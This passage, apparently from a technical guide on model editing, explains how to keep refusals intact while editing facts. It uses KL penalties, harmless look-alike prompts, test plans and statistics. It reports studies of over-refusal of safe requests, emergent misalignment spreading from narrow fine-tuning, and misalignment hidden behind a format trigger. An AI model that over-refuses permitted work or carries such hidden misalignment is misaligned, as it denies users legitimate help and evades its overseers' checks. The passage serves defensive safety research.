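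The harmless look-alikes are necessary because limiting the KL divergence on harmful requests does little to stop a model from refusing too much. With refusal and compliance as the only outcomes, an edit that raises the probability of refusing a harmful request from 99% to 99.99% produces a divergence of about 0.04 nats. If the same edit raises the probability of refusing a harmless look-alike from 2% to 74%, the divergence on that request is about 1.23 nats.

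*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026) generated such pairs automatically for political persuasion. The two requests in a pair share a topic, but one asks for manipulation and the other for something legitimate. The paper used the pairs to teach a model new refusals, but the same kind of data would suit an editor that should leave refusals unchanged.

The extra weight on early tokens matters because the opening words largely decide whether a reply is a refusal. With a weight wₜ for each position, the penalty on one saved reply is

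Σ wₜ · KLₜ / Σ wₜ

where KLₜ is the divergence at token t. Suppose an edit shifts the first token of a 100-token refusal by 2 nats and changes nothing else. The plain average is 0.02 nats. With a weight of 10 on the first five tokens and 1 on the rest, it is 20/145, or about 0.14. A limit of 0.05 would catch the shift only in the weighted version. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, observe that refusal openings appear within the first five to ten tokens, so extra weight beyond that point probably adds little.

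The original model's saved distributions take little storage if the constraint covers only these openings. At 200 kilobytes per token, ten tokens from each of 1,000 replies take 2 gigabytes.

Converting nats into refusal probabilities helps in choosing a limit. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports how often code-writing models open their replies to harmful requests with a refusal. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probability was 0.86 originally, 0.05 after harmful fine-tuning, and 0.59 when the same fine-tuning included a defense called SAFEHOLD. Counting only refusal and non-refusal, the drop from 0.86 to 0.05 is a divergence of 2.18 nats, and the drop to 0.59 is 0.17 nats. The divergence over the full vocabulary is at least this large. A limit of 0.05 nats at the first token would therefore keep the refusal probability above about 0.72 for a request that starts at 0.86, and a limit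 of 0.01 would keep it above 0.80. If the limit applies to the average over a group of requests, the probability for individual requests can still fall further.

### A KL penalty on narrow fine-tuning data

The most detailed comparison of defenses comes from Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They studied emergent misalignment (bad behavior that spreads from narrow training data to unrelated questions) rather than lost refusals, but both change behavior on inputs outside the training data.

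Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four sets of subtly harmful answers, about code, law, medicine and security, with 5,400 training examples in each. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions in three formats each, and another language model scored the replies for alignment and coherence. They compared these defenses:

- A KL penalty with λ = 0.1, computed on the harmful training examples themselves.
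- LDIFS, which penalizes changes in the model's internal activations instead of its outputs.
- A persona vector, which adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training, so that the weights have less need to move that way.
- An inoculation prompt, which tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant.
- Interleaved data, which mixes ordinary harmless instructions and answers into the training set, here amounting to 5% of its size.

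The table gives averages over the four data sets. The last column shows how well the model learned the narrow behavior, so a high figure there means the defense did not block the training.

| Defense | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Misaligned, training domain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
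| Persona vector | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| Interleaved data, random | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Interleaved data, selected | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

The KL penalty removed more than 90% of the misaligned answers to general questions, but it also cut the narrow behavior almost in half. This is unsurprising, since the penalty applied to the answers the model was supposed to learn.

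The same problem appeared on a harmless task that required answers far from the model's usual ones. Kaczér and colleagues invented arithmetic exercises in which the operators swap meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model solved 30% to 38% of them. With the KL penalty, it solved 0% or 1%, about as many as before training. The penalty did not lower scores on exercises with the usual operators, and it slightly raised the score on questions in Faroese, from 41.6% to 44.6%. Kaczér and colleagues leave open how much the penalty would hinder realistic tasks.

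For editing, this bears more on where to compute the KL divergence than on whether to use it. A penalty computed on saved replies to harmful requests doesn't directly oppose the new answer to "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" It interferes with the edit only if the edit and the refusals depend on the same weights.

The effect of a fixed coefficient also varied greatly between datasets. With λ = 0.01, the share of misaligned general answers fell from 4.0% to 1.1% on the code data, and the model still fully learned the narrow behavior. On the legal data, the same coefficient lowered the share only from 25.3% to 23.5%, and a λ large enough to stop the spread also removed most of the narrow behavior. This is another reason to set a limit in nats.

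### Penalizing internal activations instead

LDIFS comes from work on image models by Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*. They found that fine-tuning the image model CLIP on one task reduced its ability to recognize things from other tasks. Their remedy adds

λ · ‖features(θ) − features(θ₀)‖²

to the loss, where the features are internal activations from several depths of the network. Preserving only the last layer's activations was not enough. Their method reduced forgetting more than a penalty on the distance between weights did.

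The activation penalty had almost no effect on emergent misalignment, but this may be weak evidence about activation penalties in general. Kaczér and colleagues tried coefficients from 0.01 to 1, and even at 1 the model learned the narrow behavior just as well as with no defense, so the penalty was probably too weak to constrain anything. A larger coefficient might have reduced the misalignment, though it would presumably have made the narrow behavior harder to learn too.

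### Interleaved data, and what it can hide

Interleaving gave the best balance in these experiments. Kaczér and colleagues improved on random selection by choosing examples that the aligned model predicted much better than deliberately misaligned models did. Many of the top examples were refusals. Training on them led the model to give more incoherent answers to general questions, so the best version filtered refusals out.

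The most successful defense in the study therefore included as few refusals as possible, and the study did not measure whether the models still refused harmful requests. Each figure also comes from a single run. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that measured rates of emergent misalignment change substantially depending on the judge or threshold used to score the same answers.

Good results on standard questions can also be misleading. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful answers. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When a system prompt told the model to write its answer as a Python string, as in the code data, the rate was 22.3%. Training first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 good examples left the same kind of hidden misalignment.

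A refusal group could fail in a similar way. If all its harmful requests are ordinary chat messages and the edits are short factual questions or unfinished statements, the model might still refuse harmful chat messages but refuse less reliably when harmful requests are written like the edits. Some of the test requests should therefore imitate the format of the edits. It is unclear how likely this failure is with benign edits, since Dubiński and colleagues' training data contained deliberately bad answers.

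### What happens when the penalty stops

Kaczér and colleagues describe a related result from Soligo and colleagues' *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026). A KL penalty also suppressed emergent misalignment in that work, but the misalignment spread after minimal further training without the penalty. This fits Soligo and colleagues' finding that the broad solution is more stable than the narrow one, since a penalty can hold a model at the narrow solution without making that solution more stable.

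If factual edits behave similarly, the refusal group has to be part of every edit. A developer who constrains the first 1,000 edits and then makes a few without the constraint could lose the protection, as could a customer who later fine-tunes the edited model. An editor network like MEND applies no penalty when it makes an edit, so a developer using one would have to check refusals after each edit or batch instead.

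Stopping early may also help. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared late in training, after the models had nearly finished learning the intended task. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that misalignment usually grew as the training loss fell. A capped edit loss, like KLOD's, could therefore reduce the pressure on refusals before any penalty applies.

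### The wrong tokens in the reference

Wang and colleagues' experiments show how much depends on the text along which the two models are compared. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,500 news-classification examples mixed with 500 harmful ones, then measured the share of harmful requests in a test called HarmBench that got an unsafe answer. The original model's share was 7%. Their method, PACT, adds a KL penalty on the training answers and refines it in stages:

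| Training loss | Unsafe answers | News accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | 95.0% | 89.9% |
| KL over the whole vocabulary | 73.0% | 89.3% |
| KL over 50 "safety tokens" | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| Same, weighted by importance | 51.5% | 89.2% |
| Same, with a corrected reference | 10.5% | 88.7% |

The safety tokens, such as "I", "cannot" and "but", are those that the chat model favors more than its base model does when answering harmful requests. In another test, raising their scores in the base model cut the success rate of harmful requests from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising the scores of random tokens had no such effect.

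Correcting the reference made the biggest difference. On a harmful training example, the original model predicts the next word of a harmful answer that has already begun, which makes it less inclined to refuse. A KL penalty computed there therefore preserves a weakened tendency to refuse. PACT corrects for this by mixing in the predictions the original model makes when it sees only the answer so far and not the request. Saved replies avoid the problem because both models predict the words of the original model's own refusal, starting from the first.

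Wang and colleagues also tested Qi and colleagues' limit on early tokens, which had reduced unsafe answers from 88.9% to 4.6% when Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on 100 harmful examples. The new tests used different models, training data and safety tests. After training on math problems mixed with harmful examples, 80.0% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 78.5% from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were unsafe despite the limit, so a method that protects one model under one kind of training may not protect another.

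When the news data contained no harmful examples, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of unsafe answers only from 7% to 8%. This is mildly reassuring for factual edits, though Guo and colleagues found that other benign data caused severe damage.

### The cost in the three-weight model

Protecting refusals can make an edit harder or even impossible. In the three-weight model from the previous section, keeping both trivia answers fixed means the first two weights can't move. The harmful request's score then changes by 0.6 · d₃, so keeping the refusal fixed as well requires d₃ = 0, which leaves no way to make the edit.

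One option is to relax a limit. The table shows the edits that raise the edit input's score by the required 4 while minimizing the sum of squared changes in the trivia scores.

| Limit on the refusal margin | Weight change | First trivia score | Second trivia score | Probability of refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (0, 0, 5.00) | 0 | 0 | 27% |
| May fall by 0.5 | (1.34, −2.37, 4.00) | +1.34 | −2.37 | 82% |
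| May not change | (1.60, −2.85, 3.80) | +1.60 | −2.85 | 88% |

To protect the refusal, the editor has to lower the second weight enough to cancel the effect of the third, which disturbs the answer to the second trivia question. Raising the probability of refusal from 82% to 88% does somewhat more damage to both trivia answers. A developer may well accept that tradeoff, but the edit would score worse on a test that measures only trivia.

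The other option is to let the editor change more weights. Suppose it may also change a fourth weight, which affects the edit input with strength 0.5 and doesn't affect the other three prompts. The change (0, 0, 0, 8) then makes the edit and leaves both trivia questions and the refusal unchanged. But a harmful request from another category might depend only on the fourth weight, with strength 0.3. Its score would rise by 2.4, and if its refusal margin was also 2, the probability of a refusal would fall from 88% to 40%. This is the reason to test on whole categories that the constraint never included.

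A large model has far more unrestricted directions than this one. If the constraint covers the first five tokens of 500 saved refusals and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, those 2,500 predictions can restrict at most about 250 million directions, or 3% of an 8-billion-weight model. An editor that changes a single matrix has fewer directions available. The matrix that KLOD edits in Llama-3-8B has about 59 million weights, so in principle the refusals alone could restrict every direction in it. In practice, many of those restrictions probably overlap, since Springer and colleagues found that sensitivity on safety prompts is concentrated in few directions.

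### When the original model is the wrong reference

A KL penalty preserves the original model's mistakes along with its good behavior. *Steer2Edit* (2026) reports that an unmodified Llama-2-7B-Chat, an old model, refused 60.1% of about 1,000 borderline but safe requests chosen to be difficult. A penalty that includes such requests would preserve those refusals. It would also preserve harmful answers. In López-Ávila and colleagues' tests, the original Qwen3-8B gave unsafe answers to 26% of the requests in three standard sets of harmful prompts.

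A developer should therefore check the saved replies before using them. When a reply is wrong, the developer can leave the request out or write a better answer and train on that. The developer needs a policy to decide which replies are wrong. López-Ávila and colleagues point out that a civics tutor and a public-sector assistant may need different boundaries within the same topic, and that developers choose where to draw the line between persuasion and legitimate political information.

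An edit can also change what is safe to answer. Mukhoti and colleagues note that new diseases, diagnoses and treatments keep emerging in medicine. Suppose an edit lowers the maximum safe daily dose of a drug from 4 grams to 2. The original model may have said that 3 grams a day is fine, but the edited model should warn against it. A question about taking 3 grams is therefore within the edit's scope, even if it looks like a safety prompt.

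If the question stays in the refusal group, the constraint works against the edit, as it does with any in-scope question among the locality inputs. In a group of 100 requests, one correct switch from 95% "yes" to 95% "no" adds 0.027 nats to the average, more than half of a limit of 0.05. The opposite can also happen, for instance when a restricted product becomes legal to buy and the model should now answer a question it used to refuse.

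Developers therefore need to check each edit against the refusal group and remove any affected requests or give them a new target. This is trivial for an edit about the prime minister, but it could be a substantial part of the work for thousands of medical or legal edits.

### Saved replies or ordinary safety training

Instead of using a KL penalty, a developer could add harmful requests paired with written refusals to the edit data and train on them with cross-entropy. The KL penalty is lowest when the edited model matches the original, whereas cross-entropy keeps raising the probability of the written refusals, even past the original model's level.

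López-Ávila and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 40,000 harmful political requests paired with refusals. Its refusal rate on such requests rose from 9.5% to 84.8%, and unsafe answers on the three broader tests fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. But the model also refused 74% of the safe requests in a test called XSTest, up from 2%. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) had already found that a small set of safety examples improves safety a lot, but that too many can make a model excessively cautious.

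Adding about 5,000 harmless look-alikes, with a KL penalty toward the original model, fixed most of this near the boundary. In a separate comparison on held-out pairs, the model's refusal rate fell from 32.9% to 4.2% on harmless requests, but only from 91.9% to 87.7% on harmful ones. This is the most direct evidence that a KL penalty on look-alikes works, although the held-out pairs cover the same political topic as the training data.

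Safety training doesn't always cause severe over-refusal. López-Ávila and colleagues cite an earlier method, ThinkSafe, which trained the same model on more general harmful requests and had a reported refusal rate of only 1.2% on XSTest's safe requests. The source of the harmless answers also affects over-refusal. In one comparison, replacing answers from another source with Qwen3-8B's own, after checking them, lowered the XSTest refusal rate from 15.2% to 5.2%.

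Ordinary safety training has the advantage that it can strengthen refusals. When Qi and colleagues started Llama-2-7B-Chat's reply with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model went on to give harmful content for 42.1% of requests. A KL penalty would preserve that weakness. Qi and colleagues instead trained the model on 256 examples in which a reply begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal, along with the model's own saved answers to ordinary instructions. The rate of harmful replies fell to 2.8%, while the model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

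For a factual edit, the KL penalty is the more natural default, because the edit isn't supposed to change the model's safety behavior in either direction. Cross-entropy makes sense for requests where the developer has decided the original model was wrong. A developer who wants stronger refusals overall could train those first, test the result, and then use that model as the original for later edits.

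## Checking the edited model, after one edit and after thousands

After an edit, a developer needs to check what else changed. The locality scores in most editing papers are a poor guide, because an editing method can change much of a model's behavior without lowering them.

### Why the usual scores miss drift

Liu, Xu and colleagues examined three common scores:

- Exact match counts an answer only if the model writes the same string as the answer key.
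- Token accuracy gives the model the key's answer up to each token and checks whether its top choice is the next one. This procedure is called teacher forcing.
- The comparison score, standard on CounterFact, counts how often the old answer is still more likely than the edit target.

Exact match was 0.5% even on the 33% of zsRE locality questions where the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct agreed with the answer key, because the model rarely worded its answer the way the key did. Token accuracy was 40.6% on those questions and 37.6% on the rest, so it hardly depended on whether the model knew the fact. Once the model is given "Massachusetts", it can easily guess "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was.

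To test whether the scores change when the model is damaged, they made 2,000 edits at once with MEMIT and varied, over a 10,000-fold range, the coefficient that protects old associations. In the table, top-1 overlap is the percentage of prompts on which the original and edited models have the same most likely next token.

| Protection coefficient | CounterFact comparison score | CounterFact KL | CounterFact top-1 overlap | zsRE token accuracy | zsRE KL | zsRE top-1 overlap |
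| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 89.3 | 0 | 100 | 38.5 | 0 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7 | 0.015 | 95.4 | 39.4 | 0.046 | 82.6 |
| 15,000 (usual) | 87.7 | 0.431 | 76.8 | 43.4 | 0.659 | 43.6 |
| 150 | 87.1 | 0.552 | 74.1 | 42.9 | 1.032 | 29.4 |

On CounterFact, the comparison score stayed between 87.1 and 89.7 while the KL divergence grew from 0.015 to 0.552 nats. On zsRE, token accuracy was higher after editing than before, even when the model's first choice had changed on 70% of the questions. This may be because zsRE edits teach a chat model to answer as briefly as the answer key does. Exact match also rose, from 0.2% to about 5% at the usual setting.

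The comparison score was more sensitive on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where it fell from 85.5 to 68.5 as the protection got weaker. But a stable score is still not good evidence that the model is stable.

### Top-k overlap and the ranking of editors

Top-1 overlap is the simplest case of a measure that Liu, Xu and colleagues propose alongside KL divergence:

top-k overlap = |Sₖ(original) ∩ Sₖ(edited)| / k

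where Sₖ is the set of the k most likely next tokens. Suppose the original model's top five answers to the Messi question are Barcelona, PSG, Juventus, Inter and Chelsea, and the edited model's are Barcelona, PSG, Inter, London and Boris. Three of the five are the same, so top-5 overlap is 60%. Top-1 overlap is 100%, because Barcelona is still first.

Top-1 overlap requires no answer key and is easy to interpret, but it does not account for probabilities. In the first section's example, Barcelona's probability fell from 0.90 to 0.60 and the KL divergence was 0.234 nats, yet top-1 overlap stayed at 100%. In the example with three nearly equal answers, top-1 overlap would be zero at a divergence of only 0.001 nats. It therefore makes sense to report both measures.

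The table ranks ten editors by KL divergence after 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, all made in one batch.

| Editor | Edit success | Comparison score | KL | Top-1 overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WISE | 18.0 | 83.4 | 0.09 | 97.7 |
| RECT | 96.8 | 87.9 | 0.42 | 76.9 |
| MEMIT | 97.4 | 87.7 | 0.43 | 76.8 |
| NAMET | 97.4 | 87.7 | 0.43 | 76.8 |
| PRUNE | 97.5 | 87.8 | 0.43 | 76.8 |
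| EMMET | 99.8 | 87.3 | 0.54 | 74.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 95.6 | 87.2 | 0.63 | 71.2 |
| AdaEdit | 99.0 | 84.1 | 1.09 | 62.4 |
| PMET | 99.2 | 83.9 | 1.15 | 61.2 |
| RLEdit | 57.8 | 49.2 | 5.62 | 2.57 |

WISE ranks first mainly because it made few successful edits. The unedited model already scored 7.6% on edit success. AlphaEdit and MEMIT have almost the same comparison score, but AlphaEdit changed the outputs more, which fits the leakage that BetaEdit measured.

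RLEdit's last place calls for some caution because its editor network learns from long sequences of small batches, but this test made all the edits at once. Its zsRE result still shows how much token accuracy, the usual score, can miss. Accuracy fell only from 38.6% to 36.7%, while top-1 overlap was 1.65%.

The new measures also rank editors more consistently across datasets. Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. Between CounterFact and zsRE, τ was 0.75 for KL and 0.97 for top-1 overlap. Ranking editors by the comparison score on one dataset and by token accuracy on the other gave a τ of −0.09. On GPT-2 XL, τ for top-1 overlap was only 0.47.

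Liu, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they compare the models only at the last token of the prompt, so the comparison covers only the first token of the reply. It may miss an edit that changes the third sentence of an answer. Conversely, if the original model's reply would begin "Messi plays for Barcelona" and the edited model outputs only "Barcelona", top-1 overlap counts a change although the fact is the same. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) has already adopted both measures to supplement the usual locality score.

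### A test plan

A developer can cover more by having both models write full replies to several groups of prompts:

| Group | Example | Desired result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edits and rephrasings | Who is the UK PM? | The new answer |
| Held-out inputs from the sampled pool | What team does Messi play for? | Same answer as the original model |
| Near misses | Who is the president of France? | Same answer as the original model |
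| Tasks absent from the pool | A math problem, a request for code | As good as the original model's reply |
| Harmful requests | How do I pick my neighbor's lock? | A refusal, if the original model refused |
| Harmless look-alikes | How does a pin tumbler lock work? | An answer, if the original model answered |

The held-out inputs help locate a problem. If the model's outputs on them have changed, the penalty is too weak or has not carried over to new inputs of the same kind. If those outputs are stable but refusals have changed, the pool is probably too narrow.

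Liu, Chen and colleagues' benchmark, EVK-Bench, generates near misses automatically. It turns 2,000 CounterFact prompts into 6,000 noisy ones, using the same method as their KL penalty, and compares the final internal states of the original and edited models. This covers far more variations than a fixed list of questions can. With AlphaEdit on GPT-2 XL, the average similarity was 67.7, where 100 means no change. But some noisy prompts may still be about the edited fact, in which case the model should change, so the score is better used to flag possible damage than to decide whether an edited model passes.

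A model can suddenly fail at tasks absent from the pool. He, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, tested a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on five sets of math problems. Its average accuracy was 53.5% before editing, 50.7% after ten ROME edits and zero after 100. With AlphaEdit, accuracy was still 53.1% after 100 edits. But in a separate test of the same model, 100 AlphaEdit edits cut the zsRE locality score from 15.5% to 8.0%, so good math results don't guarantee that facts are intact.

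He, Song and colleagues let the models write freely instead of using teacher forcing, and had another language model grade the answers. After AlphaEdit had applied the whole zsRE set of edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reliability was 69.5%, and locality was 8.4%, down from 14.3% before editing. The paper defines locality as agreement with the original model, which would give the unedited model a score of 100%, so the grader evidently compared answers with an answer key. To measure agreement, a developer should save the original model's replies and ask the grader whether the edited model's replies give the same answers.

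Free generation doesn't always lower the scores. When Jeong and colleagues had the edited models generate answers freely for 500 CounterFact edits, KLOD's reliability was 99.6%, about the same as with teacher forcing. AlphaEdit's was 66.6%, compared with 80.3% on the full set with teacher forcing. Jeong and colleagues did not measure locality with free generation.

The developer should give the original and edited models the same chat format and generation settings, and should not tell the grader which model wrote each reply. If the software samples replies at random, the developer should also run the original model twice to see how much its replies vary without an edit.

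KL divergence at the first few tokens is still worth recording because it can show a change in the model before the replies change. If the probability of refusing falls from 99% to 80%, the model will usually still refuse, but the divergence is already 0.18 nats. The worst cases are worth checking separately because they can be far above the median. After 3,000 CounterFact edits with KLOD, the divergence on non-target tokens had a median of 0.17 nats and a 99th percentile of 3.12.

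### How many prompts are enough?

Suppose the original model refuses 300 harmful requests, and the edited model refuses all of them too. If the true rate of lost refusals is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is 0.0099, so losing none of the 300 still allows a true rate of almost 1% at 95% confidence. The upper limit is about 3/n for n prompts, so getting it down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts.

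The same calculation applies within each category of request. If the 300 prompts cover ten categories equally, each category has only 30, and finding no losses in a category is still consistent with a loss rate of up to 9.5%. The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent and represent the requests the developer cares about. Thirty requests, each reworded ten ways, provide much less evidence than 300 different requests.

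When some refusals do change, the right comparison is prompt by prompt. Suppose that on 300 harmful requests the original model refuses 280 and the edited model refuses 260. Behind those totals, the edited model has lost 24 refusals and gained 4. McNemar's test uses only the prompts on which the two models differ:

(lost − gained)² / (lost + gained) = (24 − 4)² / (24 + 4) = 14.3

If the edit were equally likely to remove a refusal as to add one, this statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time. A split at least as uneven as 24 to 4 would occur about once in 5,600 tests, so chance is a very poor explanation.

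The test doesn't measure the size of the change. Here the refusal rate fell by 6.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 3 to 10. A non-significant result also doesn't show that an edit is safe. If an edited model lost three refusals and gained none, the change would not reach the usual 5% threshold, but a developer should still read those three replies.

Repeated testing causes false alarms. A developer who runs the test at the 5% threshold after each of 50 batches should expect two or three alarms even if nothing has changed. A reasonable precaution is to confirm each alarm on fresh prompts before undoing any edits.

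### Why the reference should be the original model

In sequential editing, a developer could compare each new model with the original or with the version just before the latest edit. Comparing with the previous version lets small changes accumulate unnoticed. Suppose a harmful request has a refusal margin of 2, so the model refuses 88% of the time, and each edit lowers the margin by 0.02. After 100 edits the margin is zero and the model refuses half the time. No edit produced a divergence from the previous version above 0.00005 nats, but the divergence from the original model is 0.33 nats.

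Published methods differ in which model they compare the edited model with. RLEdit's training loss compares the current model with the original. *HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds on RLEdit but computes the KL penalty against the model before the latest edit. HiEdit's editor also selects which layers to change for each fact. After 8,000 single zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, HiEdit had a locality score of 48.4%, compared with 42.7% for RLEdit.

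The choice of layers changed too, so this result doesn't show that the previous model is a better reference. The unedited model scored only 38.6%, so the score also measures accuracy against an answer key and is weak evidence about drift.

When earlier edits changed facts on purpose, a developer should remove those inputs from the locality pool and test them against their edit targets instead of the original model. The earliest edits need particular attention. After the 8,000 edits, RLEdit's average for edit success and generality was about 80% over all edits, but 70.7% on the first 500.

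Comparing with the previous version is still useful for finding which edit caused a sudden change.

### Why an editor network goes stale

An editor network like MEND trains on the original model's gradients, so it fits the model less well as edits accumulate. Its KL penalty has the same weakness, because during training it measured only the effect of applying one edit, or one batch, to the original weights. Training therefore gives no evidence about whether an edit that is harmless to the original model is also harmless after 1,000 others.

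Mazzia and colleagues note that KnowledgeEditor, MEND and MALMEN all have this limitation, and that MEND eventually loses its ability to edit. Li, Jiang and colleagues report that such editors typically fail at around 100 edits.

The number of separate updates matters for other editors too. On zsRE with Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit's edit success after 8,000 edits was 86.8% when Li, Jiang and colleagues made the edits in batches of 20, and 16.2% when Wang, Sun and colleagues made them one at a time. The two tests may differ in other ways, but developers should test with the batch size they will use in practice.

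### What happens over thousands of edits

Gupta and colleagues made up to 1,000 CounterFact edits with ROME and 2,000 with MEMIT, one at a time, and tracked both new and earlier edits. ROME's edit success stayed near 100% and then dropped suddenly, after 100 to 1,000 edits depending on the sample. Before the drop, scores on neighboring facts had been falling steadily and the model had been slowly forgetting earlier edits. With MEMIT, the model forgot about a third as many edits as with ROME, but GPT-J still began to collapse after about 1,400 edits.

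Edit success is therefore a bad warning sign. Jeong and colleagues found an even clearer case with FT-M, a fine-tuning baseline, on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| CounterFact edits | Reliability | Locality | General ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.02 | 100 | 54.75 |
| 500 | 100 | 1.50 | 22.70 |
| 1,000 | 99.95 | 1.30 | 15.33 |
| 3,000 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 32.35 |

Locality and general ability had already collapsed at 500 edits, while reliability was still perfect. The general ability score rose later, but it averages very different tasks, so the rise isn't a recovery.

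KLOD, which penalizes changes to the non-target tokens, declined much more slowly on zsRE. As the number of edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct grew from 3,000 to 150,000, KLOD's locality fell from over 85% to about 60%, meaning that the edited model's top choice differed from the original's at about 40% of the tested positions. Its reliability was still around 90%. At 150,000 edits, locality was about 30% for LocFT-BF and 10% for UltraEdit, a method that calculates its weight changes without training.

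Jeong and colleagues call these runs sequential, but KLOD trains on all the edits together. The results therefore show how many facts one training run can hold, not what happens to a model that receives new edits every week. On Qwen with CounterFact, KLOD's locality was 44.9% after 500 edits, so more than half of the original predictions had already changed. Locality was 34.1% after 1,000 edits and 29.5% after 3,000.

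### When to stop, roll back or retrain

There is no established number of edits at which a developer should stop. Developers have to base their limits on the application, ideally before editing begins. For example, a developer might require that the upper confidence limit on lost refusals stay below 1%, with a separate limit for each category of request.

A small check after every batch could cover recent edits, some of the earliest ones, near misses and the first-token KL on harmful requests. Gupta and colleagues tested general abilities about every ten edits, using 200 examples for each task. They also tracked how far the edited layer had moved from its original weights, which takes almost no compute to measure. That distance jumped when ROME and MEMIT collapsed. But a normal distance doesn't show that refusals are intact, so the full test plan is still needed before release.

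If one batch causes a sudden change, the developer should restore the weights saved before it. To find a single bad edit in a batch of 100, they can apply half the edits, test the model, and keep halving the group that causes the damage, which takes about seven rounds.

This should work for ROME's disabling edits, because Gupta and colleagues found that they crippled even a fresh model. The edit that triggered MEMIT's collapse did no such harm when it was made first, which suggests that the damage had built up over many edits. Skipping that one edit would probably only postpone the collapse, so the developer should go back to a much earlier version of the model.

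If the edited model slowly declines until it reaches a limit, it should be rebuilt. The developer can return to the original model and train on all the edits together, except those that newer facts have replaced. This requires keeping the original weights and a complete record of the edits. Retraining an editor network on the current weights is less promising, because it barely helped MALMEN and leaves the accumulated damage in place.

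If refusals have changed but everything else is within its limits, rebuilding the model with the same constraint may well bring the problem back. The developer should first add prompts that call for refusal, and harmless prompts that resemble them, to the constraint, then repeat the edits and test on prompts the constraint did not include.

Another option is to leave the weights unchanged and supply new facts in the prompt. He, Song and colleagues tested a simple system that searches a text store for facts relevant to each question. On zsRE with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it gave the new answer 84.4% of the time and did not lower the locality score. It can still change answers to other questions when it retrieves an irrelevant fact. With Llama-2-7B-Chat on another data set, its locality score was 11.6%, compared with 29.7% for the model alone. But a developer can undo a bad entry by deleting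 it from the store.
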